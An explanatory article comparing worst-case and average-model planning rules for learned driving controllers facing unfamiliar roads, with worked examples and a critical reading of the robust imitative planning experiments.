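# Planning for the worst-case model or the average model when a learned control system meets unfamiliar conditions

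## The choice between two planning rules

Planning under model uncertainty means choosing an action when several learned models fit the available data equally well but give different predictions for the current situation. A self-driving car trained in a town without roundabouts faces this problem at its first roundabout. Many ways of steering fit its training recordings of straight roads and ordinary junctions, but some of them would take the car straight across the central island.

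The car's planner, the software that picks a path for the next few seconds, can choose the path that does best under its least favourable model, or the path that does best on average over its models. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) sets up the roundabout case in a driving simulator and writes both rules in one framework. The worst-case rule makes it harder for one over-confident model to steer the car into a crash, but it also tends to make the car slow, hesitant or stationary, so trips may be delayed or left unfinished. Engineers call this loss of progress in exchange for a safety margin "conservatism".

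### Ensembles and what their disagreement measures

A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data the system learned from. To find out how far the data determine what to do there, engineers usually train an ensemble of several copies of one network on the same task, each with its own random starting weights and its own order or sample of the data. The copies learn different solutions, but the data constrain them to make nearly the same predictions on the streets of the training town. They have no such constraint at the roundabout, so the spread of their predictions or scores, called their disagreement, can serve as a sign that the scene is unfamiliar.

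Disagreement between ensemble members is meant to capture model uncertainty (also called epistemic uncertainty), which is uncertainty about which model is right. Outcome uncertainty (aleatoric uncertainty) remains even if the right model is known. For example, a driver who knows roundabouts well still cannot tell whether a van in the circle will leave at the next exit. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the common practice of using the uncertainty within each member's prediction to represent outcome uncertainty and the disagreement between members to represent model uncertainty. This split works only if the models are flexible enough. When straight-line models are fitted to a strongly curved relationship, they are all wrong in the same way, and their shared error shows up as outcome uncertainty.

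Averaging can hide whether the models disagree or the outcome is random. Suppose two of three models give the van a 100% chance of leaving and the third gives it a 0% chance. The averaged model gives a two-thirds chance, just as it would if the driver really did leave two times in three. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) works this out in general. When engineers will deploy one of several candidate models, disagreement is a separate term in the total uncertainty, but when they deploy the ensemble as a single model, that term becomes part of the model's ordinary randomness. A planner that uses disagreement therefore has to keep each model's score separate.

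Disagreement among ensemble members can fail to reveal unfamiliar inputs. The method does not compare inputs with the training data, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out in a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, so it works only if the members happen to respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested networks that process data laid out as nodes and links, and found that members with different weights computed nearly the same function. The members still agreed when the inputs shifted and their errors grew.

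Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a more basic reason for doubt. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits an input, not whether the input resembles the training data. A network trained only to tell trucks from cars may confidently label a dog a truck, yet be unsure about a blurred but familiar vehicle. Li and colleagues argue that ensembles do not fix this problem.

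The usual definition of model uncertainty as the part that more data would remove is also a problem, because it matters where the data comes from. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case with two regions. Labels in the first region are coin flips, and a hidden bit fixes the label in the second. All the training examples come from the first region, and no number of them gives any information about the bit, though a single example from the second region would reveal it. Similarly, another million kilometres in the town without roundabouts may give the car no information about roundabouts. Young also proves, for two idealised kinds of training, that ensemble disagreement depends on the training procedure and not on the real uncertainty. In one, disagreement shrinks to zero while the uncertainty does not change. In the other, which is closer to how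 engineers train ordinary ensembles, disagreement is noise left over from the random starting weights, and a training setting determines its scale.

Disagreement among the models can still be useful, but low disagreement is weak evidence of safety, and neither planning rule fixes that. If every model gives a dangerous path the same high score, the minimum and the mean of the scores are equal, so the choice between the rules makes no difference.

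### The two rules

Write $y$ for a candidate plan, $x$ for what the car's sensors report, and $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$ for the members of the ensemble. Each member gives the plan a score. In the driving planner of Filos and colleagues the score is a log-likelihood,

$$s_k(y) = \log q(y \mid x;\theta_k),$$

which is high when model $k$ considers the plan typical of an expert driver in that scene. Worst-case planning chooses

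$$y_{\text{worst}} = \arg\max_y \; \min_k \; s_k(y),$$

the plan whose lowest score is highest. Average-model planning chooses

$$y_{\text{avg}} = \arg\max_y \; \sum_k w_k\, s_k(y),$$

where $w_k$ is the probability of model $k$ given the data. In an ensemble the weights are normally all $1/K$.

The first rule descends from the statistician Abraham Wald. According to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008), Wald introduced the principle of minimising the maximum risk in 1939, as one solution to a general problem of deciding from data. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved under weak conditions that such minimax solutions exist, using results about two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In the driving case the planner moves first by choosing a path, and an imagined opponent answers with the model under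 which that path looks worst. (Minimising the largest loss and maximising the smallest score are the same thing with the sign reversed.)

The second rule comes from Bayesian decision theory, which weights every hypothesis by its probability given the data and takes the action with the best expected value. The two traditions are closely related. Wald's 1939 paper already contained the idea of a least favourable prior distribution, the weighting of hypotheses that is worst for the decision-maker, and in many problems the minimax choice is the Bayesian choice under that weighting. Disputes between the rules are therefore often about how much weight to give the most pessimistic model.

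Worst-case planning over an ensemble ranks each plan by its lowest expected value under any of the models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes this kind of rule, which uses expected values under a set of probability distributions, from maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome. If every model gives a plan a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, maximin ranks the plan as if the crash were certain, while worst-case planning weights the crash by its one-in-a-million probability.

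Many people seem to judge a bet by something like its lowest expected value. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black justifies both preferences. Ranking the bets by their lowest expected value across the possible proportions does, because with a prize of 1 those values are 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

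### Three models, two plans

Suppose the ensemble has three models. Plan A drives through the roundabout at normal speed, and plan B creeps round the edge. Two models score A as typical of expert driving and the third scores it as very unlikely, while all three give B a middling score. The table also includes a version of A with a lower score from the third model, and a second scene discussed below.

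| Plan | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Log of the averaged probability | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −1, −10 | −4 | −10 | −1.4 | 18 |
| A, third model harsher | −1, −1, −16 | −6 | −16 | −1.4 | 50 |
| B | −5, −5, −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Second scene: drive on | −2, −2, −12 | −5.3 | −12 | −2.4 | 22.2 |
| Second scene: stop | −9, −9, −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | 0 |

In the first version, average-model planning picks A (a mean of −4 against −5 for B), while worst-case planning picks B (a minimum of −5 against −10 for A). If the third model's score for A falls below −13, average-model planning picks B as well. At −16, for example, the mean for A is −6. When log-likelihoods are averaged, a low enough score from any one model can therefore make the planner reject an option.

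That veto depends on averaging the logarithms. Filos and colleagues note that their average rule amounts to a geometric mean of the models' likelihoods. The textbook Bayesian average is instead an ordinary mean of the probabilities, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k q(y\mid x;\theta_k)$. A's probabilities are about 0.37, 0.37 and nearly zero. Their mean is 0.25, against less than 0.01 for B, so A wins easily. Lowering A's third score from −10 to −16, or to −1,000, barely changes the mean, because a probability cannot fall below zero.

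The average of $K$ models' probabilities is at least $1/K$ of the highest one. With three models, the logarithm of that average is within 1.1 of the best model's score, so this kind of average is closer to a best-case rule than to a compromise. In a paper, "model averaging" may refer to averaging either the probabilities or their logarithms, and averaging the logarithms is already a fairly cautious rule.

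In the second scene, driving on is correct, but the third model is faulty and scores it at −12. The minimum rule selects stopping, because stopping has a worst score of −9, compared with −12 for driving on. The mean rule selects driving on, which has an average score of −5.3. If the third model were right and the other two wrong, the scores would be the same, but stopping would prevent a crash, so a planner cannot distinguish the two cases from the scores alone.

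Filos and colleagues detect unfamiliar scenes by measuring the variance of a plan's scores across the ensemble. For plan A the variance is 18, because the scores lie 3, 3 and −6 from their mean and the squares 9, 9 and 36 average to 18. Driving on in the second scene, with its faulty model, has a variance of 22.2. A threshold that flags the dangerous plan will also flag the good one. The creeping plan B has a variance of zero, so a worst-case planner that chooses B and checks only that plan will get no warning, although the scene is just as strange as before.

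### Rules in between

The choice in each scene depends on how much weight the third model receives. If that weight is $w$ and the other two models share the rest, plan A scores $-1-9w$ and loses to B once $w$ exceeds 4/9. In the second scene, driving on loses to stopping only when $w$ exceeds 0.7. The mean uses a weight of one third, and the minimum in effect uses a weight of one. Any weight between 4/9 and 0.7 would avoid plan A and still drive on in the second scene.

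Conditional value at risk (CVaR) moves between these ends in a principled way. It averages over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the cases. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, define it for a random cost $Z$; with the integration variable rearranged, the definition reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}\mathrm{VaR}_\tau(Z)\,d\tau,$$

where the value at risk $\mathrm{VaR}_\tau(Z)$ is the smallest cost that $Z$ exceeds with probability at most $\tau$. Applied to three equally weighted models, $\alpha=1$ gives the mean and $\alpha=1/3$ the minimum. At $\alpha=2/3$ the rule averages the two lowest scores, so that A gets −5.5 and loses to B, while driving on in the second scene gets −7 and beats stopping. This is the same as letting an opponent choose the weights, but capping the weight of any one model at one half.

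The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists older rules that mix the worst case with another value. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of the lowest and highest values. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed averaging the lowest value with the value under one's best estimate, which is weighted by one's confidence in that estimate. Under their rule, if the best estimate is the plain mean, a planner would need more than 83% confidence in it to choose A over B.

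Researchers who train controllers from fixed data sets also adjust the level of caution by ranking the models by score and optimising the $k$-th lowest score. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, note that $k=1$ is the worst case and is often considered too conservative. Their method averages over the $k$ lowest-scoring models, giving exponentially more weight to those with lower scores.

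The disagreement penalty takes the mean score and subtracts a multiple of the spread:

$$\bar{s}(y) - \beta\,\sigma(y),$$

with $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores, or sometimes their variance. For plan A the standard deviation is 4.2, so any $\beta$ above about 0.24 rejects it in favour of B. Stopping in the second scene takes a $\beta$ of about 0.78. The penalty is easy to compute, which explains much of its popularity, but it has an odd defect. It punishes spread in either direction, including the case where one model likes a plan unusually well.

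Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which penalising variance favours the worse controller. Two controllers face four equally likely disturbances, with costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the first and 2, 2, 3 and 4 for the second. The first has a lower cost under one disturbance and the same cost under the others, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second, so the penalised rule picks the second. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance leads to the same choice by a smaller margin (3.62 against 3.58). The mean, CVaR and the minimum never rank a plan below one that it matches or beats in every case.

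### What each side has going for it

The best argument for planning for the worst case is that the averaging weights are least trustworthy where they matter. A Bayesian average is only as good as its posterior, the probabilities assigned to the models after seeing the data. Where there are no data, the posterior is the same as the prior, the probabilities the designer assumed beforehand. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) show this in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, using images of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black. The network weights attached to those pixels are always multiplied by zero in training, so the data contain no information about them, and a faithful Bayesian method keeps drawing them at random from the prior. When noise lights up the corners at test time, these random weights disturb the prediction.

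On a standard set of small photographs, a Bayesian average over networks beat ordinary training by more than 5 percentage points on familiar images, but on heavily pixelated ones it scored 44% and ordinary training scored 69%. Similarly, an ensemble at a roundabout weights its models equally by default, and those weights have not been tested on any recording of a roundabout.

This is limited evidence against ensembles. In the same experiments, ensembles of conventionally trained networks did much better than Bayesian networks. On digits altered by fog or changed brightness, they stayed above 90% accuracy, while one Bayesian network fell to about chance. The experiments also tested image classification rather than driving. Taking the minimum has a related problem. It ignores the weights but still depends on which models are in the ensemble. If none of them gives a bad score to driving over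 the island, the minimum will not penalize that plan.

The other argument for planning for the worst case is that a crash cannot be undone, while a stopped car can look again or ask for help. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) proves theorems along these lines about an idealised agent that maximises worst-case expected reward over a set of world-models. One parameter sets how many models the set includes. Given an assumption about the agent's models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, avoid causing unprecedented events. The agent can hand control to a mentor, such as a human, at any step. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. So pessimism need not permanently stop the agent from acting on its own, but the result depends heavily on having a mentor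 to learn from.

Defenders of the average can answer that the penalty for a collision should reflect its irreversibility. If that penalty is 1,000 and a plan has a 1% chance of a collision, the plan's expected penalty is 10. If stopping has a penalty of 5, the average planner stops, without needing to take a minimum over the models. Now suppose the three models' estimates of the chance of a collision are 0, 0 and 3%, and stopping has a penalty of 20. With equal weights, the average chance is still 1%, so the average planner compares 10 with 20 and drives, while the worst-case planner compares 30 with 20 and stops. Whether stopping is right depends on how credible the 3% estimate is, and therefore on how much weight that model should get.

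This defence depends on someone having chosen a sensible collision cost, and Majumdar and Pavone warn that tuning costs until the behaviour looks right can turn into "cost function hacking". It also does not apply to a planner that scores plans by their likeness to expert driving, because a log-likelihood contains no collision cost and can be low for a plan that is unusual but harmless.

A stronger argument for the average is that, under the minimum, one bad model can determine which plan is chosen. Suppose each member has an independent 5% chance of scoring a given scene badly. The chance that at least one does so is 14% with three members and 64% with twenty. Adding members can only lower a plan's minimum or leave it unchanged, so a bigger ensemble, normally an improvement, makes this planner more pessimistic. If one member scores every plan far below the others, it supplies the minimum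 for all of them, and small differences between its scores determine the choice. In a mean of logs, a constant offset shifts every plan's score equally and so doesn't affect the choice.

Filos and colleagues suggest CVaR for ensembles that may contain a pessimistic but trivial model. That seems right to me as a general design choice, because the pure minimum makes sense only when every model in the ensemble is credible.

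### Three things called "worst case"

Papers on driving and robotics use the phrase to mean at least three different things, and results about one do not apply to the others.

The worst case, as defined above, is the worst ensemble member. It is uncertain which learned model is right, so the planner plans for the least favourable one. Within each model, other drivers may still behave normally.

A planner that prepares for the worst behaviour of other road users is guarding against bad outcomes, such as the oncoming car swerving or the van braking for no reason, and it may do so even with a single model that it trusts completely. Guarding against every possible movement would rule out almost all driving, since some movement by another vehicle could make nearly any plan fail. Majumdar and Pavone are referring to this kind of assessment when they remark that a car whose goal is never to crash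 "would never leave the garage". Workable versions of this rule therefore assume limits on what other road users will do.

In control engineering, "worst case" most often means the worst physical disturbance. An engineer sets a bound on gusts, tyre slip or sensor error and designs a controller that keeps the car near its planned path for any disturbance within that bound. Majumdar and Pavone accept worst-case assessment for low-level tasks such as following a trajectory. This approach has little downside when the bounds are tight, but it offers no protection if the planned path itself leads over the island.

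### Counting collisions and conservatism together

A parked car has no collisions, so any rule that makes a car stop more often will lower the collision count, even if the car has not become better at choosing when to stop.

Suppose two planners each attempt 100 trips of one kilometre, with a roundabout halfway. Planner X enters every roundabout and crashes in 10 of them. Planner Y stops for good in front of 80, enters the other 20 and crashes in 2. Y has a fifth of X's collisions, but both crash in one of every ten roundabouts they enter. The collision rate per kilometre is also misleading, because Y adds half a safe kilometre on each trip it abandons. X covers 95 kilometres and Y covers 59, which gives 0.11 and 0.03 collisions per kilometre. Only the number of finished trips, 90 for X and 18 for Y, shows that Y avoided collisions by abandoning trips.

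Driving simulators often count collisions and traffic-rule violations together as infractions, so a drop in infractions may consist mostly of fewer clipped lane markings. Filos and colleagues report infractions per kilometre alongside a success rate, the share of trips that reach the destination without any infraction. The success rate falls when a car stops and never arrives, but it counts a crash and an endless wait as the same failure.

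A fair comparison reports collisions, unfinished trips and delay separately, preferably at several settings of $\alpha$ or $\beta$. If a new rule has fewer collisions than the old one at the same share of finished trips, it selects better plans. If it has fewer collisions but also finishes fewer trips, the old rule might have done just as well with a more cautious setting.

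## Robust imitative planning on unfamiliar roads

Filos and colleagues tested worst-case and average-model planning in the same simulated car on the same unfamiliar roads, so their experiment is the most direct comparison of the two rules. In their method, robust imitative planning, the car imitates an expert driver, and the rule for combining its models of that driver is meant to keep the car safe when the models disagree.

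The driving system is now outdated. The experiment dates from 2020 and ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a planner that matches expert driving on one of CARLA's current benchmarks. But unfamiliar roads are still a problem. When the PlanT researchers left one town out of the training data, their planner did much worse.

### How the planner picks a path

The expert is CARLA's autopilot, a rule-based program that comes with the simulator. Each training example pairs a scene, which the car observes mainly by laser scanner, with the path the autopilot then took. A model in the ensemble learns to predict this path one position at a time. Given the scene $x$ and the positions so far, model $k$ outputs a normal distribution for the next position $s_t$, with a centre $\mu_k$ and a spread $\Sigma_k$. The density of a whole path is the product

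$$q(y\mid x;\theta_k)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal N\big(s_t;\ \mu_k(y_{<t},x),\ \Sigma_k(y_{<t},x)\big).$$

Training adjusts the network to maximize the density it assigns to the autopilot's real paths. Each prediction depends on the earlier positions, so a model can represent a fork in the road. Once a path has begun to bend left, the model predicts that it will continue left.

The example in the project's code library, *OATomobile*, loads an ensemble of four such models.

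The models capture how the expert drives but not where this particular trip is going. A route planner, much like a satnav, supplies a goal position a short way ahead, and a second term rewards plans that end near it. The car then looks for

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_y\ \Big[\bigoplus_k \log q(y\mid x;\theta_k)\Big]+\log p(\mathcal G\mid y).$$

The symbol $\bigoplus$ stands for the combining rule, which is the minimum for worst-case planning and the mean for average-model planning. Filos and colleagues also tried the maximum, a "best-case" rule that uses the score from whichever model rates the plan highest. The goal term sits outside the combining rule because it is the same for every model. It is a bell curve centered on the goal position, and the designer chooses its width.

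With a single model, the objective reduces to an earlier method from *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine, 2018), which serves as the main baseline. That method plans the next four seconds as 40 positions. When Rhinehart and colleagues put all the goals on the wrong side of the road and widened the goal term's bell curve, the imitation score outweighed the bad directions. The car mostly kept to the correct lane and completed all ten trips in the training town and seven of ten in another.

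To find the best path, the planner starts from a candidate path, computes how a small shift in each position would change the total score, moves the positions to raise the score, and repeats. The average rule uses every model to compute each shift, while the minimum rule uses only the model that gives the path the lowest score at that step. An ordinary feedback controller turns the finished path into steering, throttle and braking.

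This kind of search is risky with one model because it will find any path that the model overrates. Filos and colleagues illustrate this with an ensemble in which two models each give their top score to a different path that ends in a crash. When the planner combines the scores, a third, safe path scores higher than both.

### An average that is already cautious

The average here is a geometric mean, so one very low score can be enough to reject a plan. In the extreme case, a zero from one member rules an option out, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the "veto effect". No driving model has an absolute veto, because normal distributions never reach zero. But their log-density falls with the square of the distance from the centre, so a model's score quickly becomes very low as a path moves away from the model's prediction.

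A simplified case shows what each rule does with a disagreement about steering. Three models predict where an expert would be a moment from now, measured across the road. Two predict 0 metres and the third predicts 6 metres to the left, all with a spread of 1 metre. Leaving the goal aside, the rules choose as follows:

- The ordinary mean of the densities is highest at about 0 metres, where the majority is.
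- The average of the logs is highest at 2 metres, the mean of the three predictions.
- The minimum is highest at 3 metres, halfway between the extremes.

If the third model's spread were half a metre, it would count four times as much as each of the others in the average of the logs, and the choice would move to 4 metres. Averaging therefore gives an over-confident model more influence over the choice.

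Worst-case planning in this form looks for a compromise path, one to which no model assigns a very low likelihood, rather than making the car brake. This helps when the extreme predictions are both wrong and the correct path lies between them. But if the road passes on both sides of a traffic island, the compromise runs into the island. The planner may avoid this because real plans have many positions and the models can represent forks, but neither rule guarantees it.

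Whether a geometric mean is too cautious depends on how over-confident the models are. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that for yes-or-no predictions from two sources with separate evidence, the geometric mean is exactly right when both sources report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. Nobody measured whether the driving models were close to that over-confident.

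The combining rules are all cases of the generalised mean, $\big(\frac1K\sum_k q_k^{\,r}\big)^{1/r}$. Setting $r=1$ gives the ordinary mean, and the limits at $r=0$, $-\infty$ and $+\infty$ give the geometric mean, the minimum and the maximum. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that only values of $r$ from 0 to 1 systematically improve log-likelihood over the individual models. By that standard, the minimum and the maximum are both poor ways to make predictions. However, a planner uses the combined score to choose a path, and it may still choose a bad path using a rule that predicts well.

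*Robust Imitative Planning* (Tigas, Filos and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the driving project, tested five planning rules at different points on this scale. Each rule planned a path to the point that the autopilot had reached in a recording, and the path was then checked against the simulator's map to see whether it left the road. The test was open-loop, meaning that no car followed the paths.

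| Rule | $r$ | Off-road plans, training town | Off-road plans, roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | – | 10.6% | 68.0% |
| Maximum | $+\infty$ | 10.0% | 65.7% |
| Ordinary mean | 1 | 10.1% | 65.9% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 5.3% | 32.1% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 9.1% | 31.4% |
| Minimum | $-\infty$ | 9.1% | 32.0% |

At roundabouts, taking the geometric mean of the probabilities worked much better than taking their ordinary mean, which worked no better than taking the maximum. The minimum performed the same as the geometric mean at roundabouts and worse in the training town. The geometric mean also produced fewer off-road plans than the minimum in all four of the other towns, for example 6.8% against 12.0% in Town 5.

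These results favour planning for the average model, but readers can't tell how noisy they are because Tigas and colleagues give each figure an error margin equal to the figure itself, which must be a mistake.

### Expert-like is not the same as safe

Because the scores contain no collision cost, worst-case planning here judges a plan by the model that rates it least typical, rather than the model that predicts the most damage.

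A hazard that the recordings don't cover needs its own penalty in the planning objective, as a simulated test by Rhinehart and colleagues shows. They placed potholes near the route and marked them on a map that the imitation model did not use. In the training town, the car hit 177 of 230 potholes. After they added a pothole penalty to the objective, it hit 10 of 230. In a second town, the count fell from 82 of 154 to 35. However, the car drifted into the wrong lane more often with the penalty, and successful trips fell from 100% to 90% in the first town and 70% in the second. The first version of the car had no way to detect the potholes, so hitting them was not a failure of imitation. Robust imitative planning also lacks such a penalty, since it has only the goal term.

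Pessimism about expert-likeness can therefore reject a good plan or accept a dangerous one. Swerving onto a verge to avoid a child may be the right thing to do, even though it is untypical of expert driving. Every model may also give a high score to driving straight on, which is typical, even if there is an unfamiliar object in the lane.

The planner also gives stopping no special treatment. Rhinehart and colleagues found that once the car had stopped, a version of their model without traffic-light information sometimes rated moving no higher than staying still. They fixed this by adding the state of the light as an input. A car of this kind can therefore stay still because that resembles the recorded driving, whether or not its rule for combining the models' scores is cautious.

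### The CARNOVEL results

The existing CARLA tests did not show how planners cope with new kinds of road, because systems trained in the simulator's Town01 could reach success rates of almost 100% in Town02. Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL, in which planners train only on recordings from Town01 and are tested elsewhere. It has 27 tasks in four families: seven turns at unusual angles, eleven drives in a busy town, four hills and five roundabouts. Each planner attempted every task ten times from randomised starting states, making 270 trips.

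The table gives the success rate (trips finished without an infraction) and the number of infractions per kilometre, with the error margins as published.

| Family | Measure | Worst case | Average | Best case | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns (70 trips) | Success, % | 87.1 ± 14.2 | 84.3 ± 14.2 | 68.6 ± 9.0 | 74.3 ± 11.3 |
| | Infractions | 4.91 ± 3.60 | 7.86 ± 5.70 | 7.93 ± 3.73 | 5.56 ± 4.06 |
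| Busy town (110 trips) | Success, % | 62.7 ± 5.2 | 64.5 ± 23.3 | 50.9 ± 20.6 | 47.1 ± 14.5 |
| | Infractions | 3.17 ± 2.04 | 5.86 ± 3.99 | 3.74 ± 5.52 | 8.47 ± 5.22 |
| Hills (40 trips) | Success, % | 87.5 ± 13.2 | 97.5 ± 7.9 | 75.0 ± 0.0 | 70.0 ± 10.5 |
| | Infractions | 1.83 ± 1.73 | 0.26 ± 0.54 | 5.49 ± 4.03 | 6.87 ± 4.09 |
| Roundabouts (50 trips) | Success, % | 42.0 ± 6.3 | 38.0 ± 6.3 | 6.0 ± 9.7 | 20.0 ± 9.4 |
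| | Infractions | 4.32 ± 1.91 | 5.48 ± 5.56 | 6.78 ± 7.05 | 6.19 ± 4.73 |

The worst-case and average rules both succeeded more often than the single model in all four families. The worst-case rule had fewer infractions than the average rule in three of them. The average rule did clearly better on hills and had a slightly higher success rate in the busy town. The best-case rule completed 3 of its 50 roundabout trips.

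When the percentages are converted back into trips, the worst-case rule had 186 successes (61 on abnormal turns, 69 in the busy town, 35 on hills and 21 at roundabouts). The average rule had 188 (59, 71, 39 and 19, in the same order). The single model had about 142 and the best-case rule 137. Taking low scores into account therefore made a large difference to the number of successful trips, but the choice between the minimum and the average made almost none.

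Multiplying each infraction rate by the average distance driven and the number of trips gives roughly 154 infractions for the worst-case rule, 242 for the average, 252 for the best case and 333 for the single model, assuming that the published rates are total infractions over total distance. By this estimate, the worst-case rule had about a third fewer infractions than the average rule and the same number of successes. That would be good evidence for the worst-case rule if the measurements were better.

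### How far to trust the table

The published error margins overlap heavily, and their meaning is uncertain. Filos and colleagues label them standard errors, but for success rates they match the standard deviation over ten rounds in which the car tries each task once. For instance, if the car completes four hills in nine rounds and three in the other, the result is exactly 97.5 ± 7.9. If theـmargins are standard deviations, the uncertainty in each average success rate is only about a third of the printed figure.

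A bigger problem is that repeating a task ten times evidently adds little information, so the 50 roundabout trips are closer to a sample of five. On the same reading, the best-case rule's 75.0 ± 0.0 on hills means it completed three of the four tasks in every round, probably the same three. At roundabouts, the average rule completed two of the five tasks in nine rounds and one in the other, while the worst-case rule completed two in nine rounds and three in the other.

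On hills, the average rule failed once and the worst-case rule failed five times. Even if all 40 trips were independent, two equally good planners would show a gap at least this large about one time in five.

Infractions include more than collisions, and a single trip can produce several. On abnormal turns, the average rule failed 11 trips and the single model failed 18, yet the average rule had the higher infraction rate. By the estimate above, the average rule had about five infractions per failed trip, the worst-case rule about four, and the single model a little over two. The rate therefore depends heavily on what a car does after its first mistake, such as scraping along a wall or returning to its lane. The table doesn't show which rule causes fewer collisions.

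The unit is also unclear. The column heading multiplies the rates by one thousandth, but the text of the paper gives "0.26 infractions per driven kilometre". The 40 hill trips total about 8 kilometres, so a single infraction would give a rate of about 0.13 per kilometre, and a rate a thousand times lower than 0.26 is impossible. The factor probably belongs to a rate per metre. The 0.26 figure is the average rule's result on hills, which is the best in the table.

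Filos and colleagues report the distance driven but no travel times, speeds or stops, so their results don't measure delay. In three families, the car drove nearly the same distance under both rules. At roundabouts it averaged 217 metres under the worst-case rule and 271 under the average rule, although it completed slightly more trips under the worst-case rule. The failed trips under that rule may have ended early because the car waited at the entrance or crashed sooner. This gap in distance is the only sign of conservatism in the experiment, and it could be noise.

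Driving farther can also make a planner's infraction rate per kilometre look better. Another baseline, "learning by cheating", trains a camera-based driver to copy a teacher network that has access to the simulator's true state. On hills, this driver completed only half its trips, but it averaged 541 metres per trip, while the imitative planners averaged less than 200. Its infraction rate was 1.61 per kilometre, lower than the worst-case rule's 1.83. In the busy town, the teacher network had a higher success rate (65.5%) and fewer infractions per kilometre (2.59) than both rules, but it used information that no real car has.

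The table supports the fairly modest conclusion that an ensemble with either rule drives better on unfamiliar roads than a single model, and that the worst-case rule may reduce infractions somewhat further. Later papers from other groups, including *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022), have reused the benchmark with robust imitative planning as a baseline.

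### Recorded drives in Boston and Singapore

Filos and colleagues also ran the planner on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives on real roads. They gave the planner no goal. It proposed the path it scored as most typical of an expert, and they measured how far this path was from the recorded one.

| Rule | Boston, mean distance (m) | Boston, distance at end of path (m) | Singapore, mean distance (m) | Singapore, distance at end of path (m) |
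|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 3.29 | 7.45 | 3.43 | 8.09 |
| Average | 3.39 | 7.62 | 3.48 | 8.19 |
| Best case | 3.53 | 7.92 | 3.57 | 8.39 |
| Single model | 3.64 | 8.22 | 3.82 | 8.91 |

With 2,073 scenes in Boston and 1,189 in Singapore, the error margins on the mean distances are small, at most 5 centimetres. The ranking is the same in both cities and looks more reliable than any of the CARNOVEL results. But the worst-case rule beats averaging by only 10 centimetres in Boston and 5 in Singapore, and all the plans are off by about the width of a lane.

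The test scenes may not have been unfamiliar, either. Filos and colleagues used the dataset's standard split into training and test scenes, and they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a shift between the two.

A plan's distance from the recorded path is also a weak test for compromise paths. If a driver is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a plan that goes straight into the obstacle is, on average, no further from the recorded path than a plan that picks one side. The measure therefore doesn't penalise the failure that averaging and taking the minimum are most prone to.

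### Disagreement four seconds before a crash

Even if neither rule finds a safe path, disagreement among the models might give a warning. To test this, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash for each method and measured the method's uncertainty four seconds before the crash. For robust imitative planning, they used the variance of the models' scores for the plan. A single model has no such variance, so they used the plan's negative log-likelihood, which is high when the plan is unlikely under the model.

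They found the variance to be a useful detector, while the single model's score could not predict the crashes. This makes sense, because a single model that confidently overrates a path gives no sign of its mistake. The result also shows that the ensemble adds information missing from one model's score.

However, every scene in the sample led to a crash. An alarm that sounded all the time would therefore catch all 50. The test does not measure how often the variance is high on uneventful drives, so it is unclear how often a car with this alarm would stop for no reason.

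The planner still chose a path that led to a crash, even though the warning was available four seconds ahead. Ranking candidate paths more cautiously is not enough if they are all bad, so Filos and colleagues also built a variant that asks a human driver for help when the variance is too high.

### Why a fixed library of paths failed

Gradient search is slow, and a car needs a new plan several times a second. A faster method is to prepare a library of paths in advance, then score each one and choose the best. Tigas and colleagues grouped the autopilot's four-second paths into 128 clusters and kept the centre of each. They reported a 400-fold gain in speed and presented the library as the way to run the planner in real time.

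A year later, Filos and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Searching their library of 64 paths was 20 times faster than gradient search and did no harm in familiar scenes. They found the library "not useful" in unfamiliar scenes, though they give no figures, and went back to gradient search for CARNOVEL.

The likely reason is that all the paths were typical of driving in Town01, which has no roundabouts or oddly angled turns, so the library may contain no path with the right curve. Both the minimum and the mean rule can choose only from the library. If all 64 candidates leave the road, the worst-case rule still selects the one with the highest minimum score.

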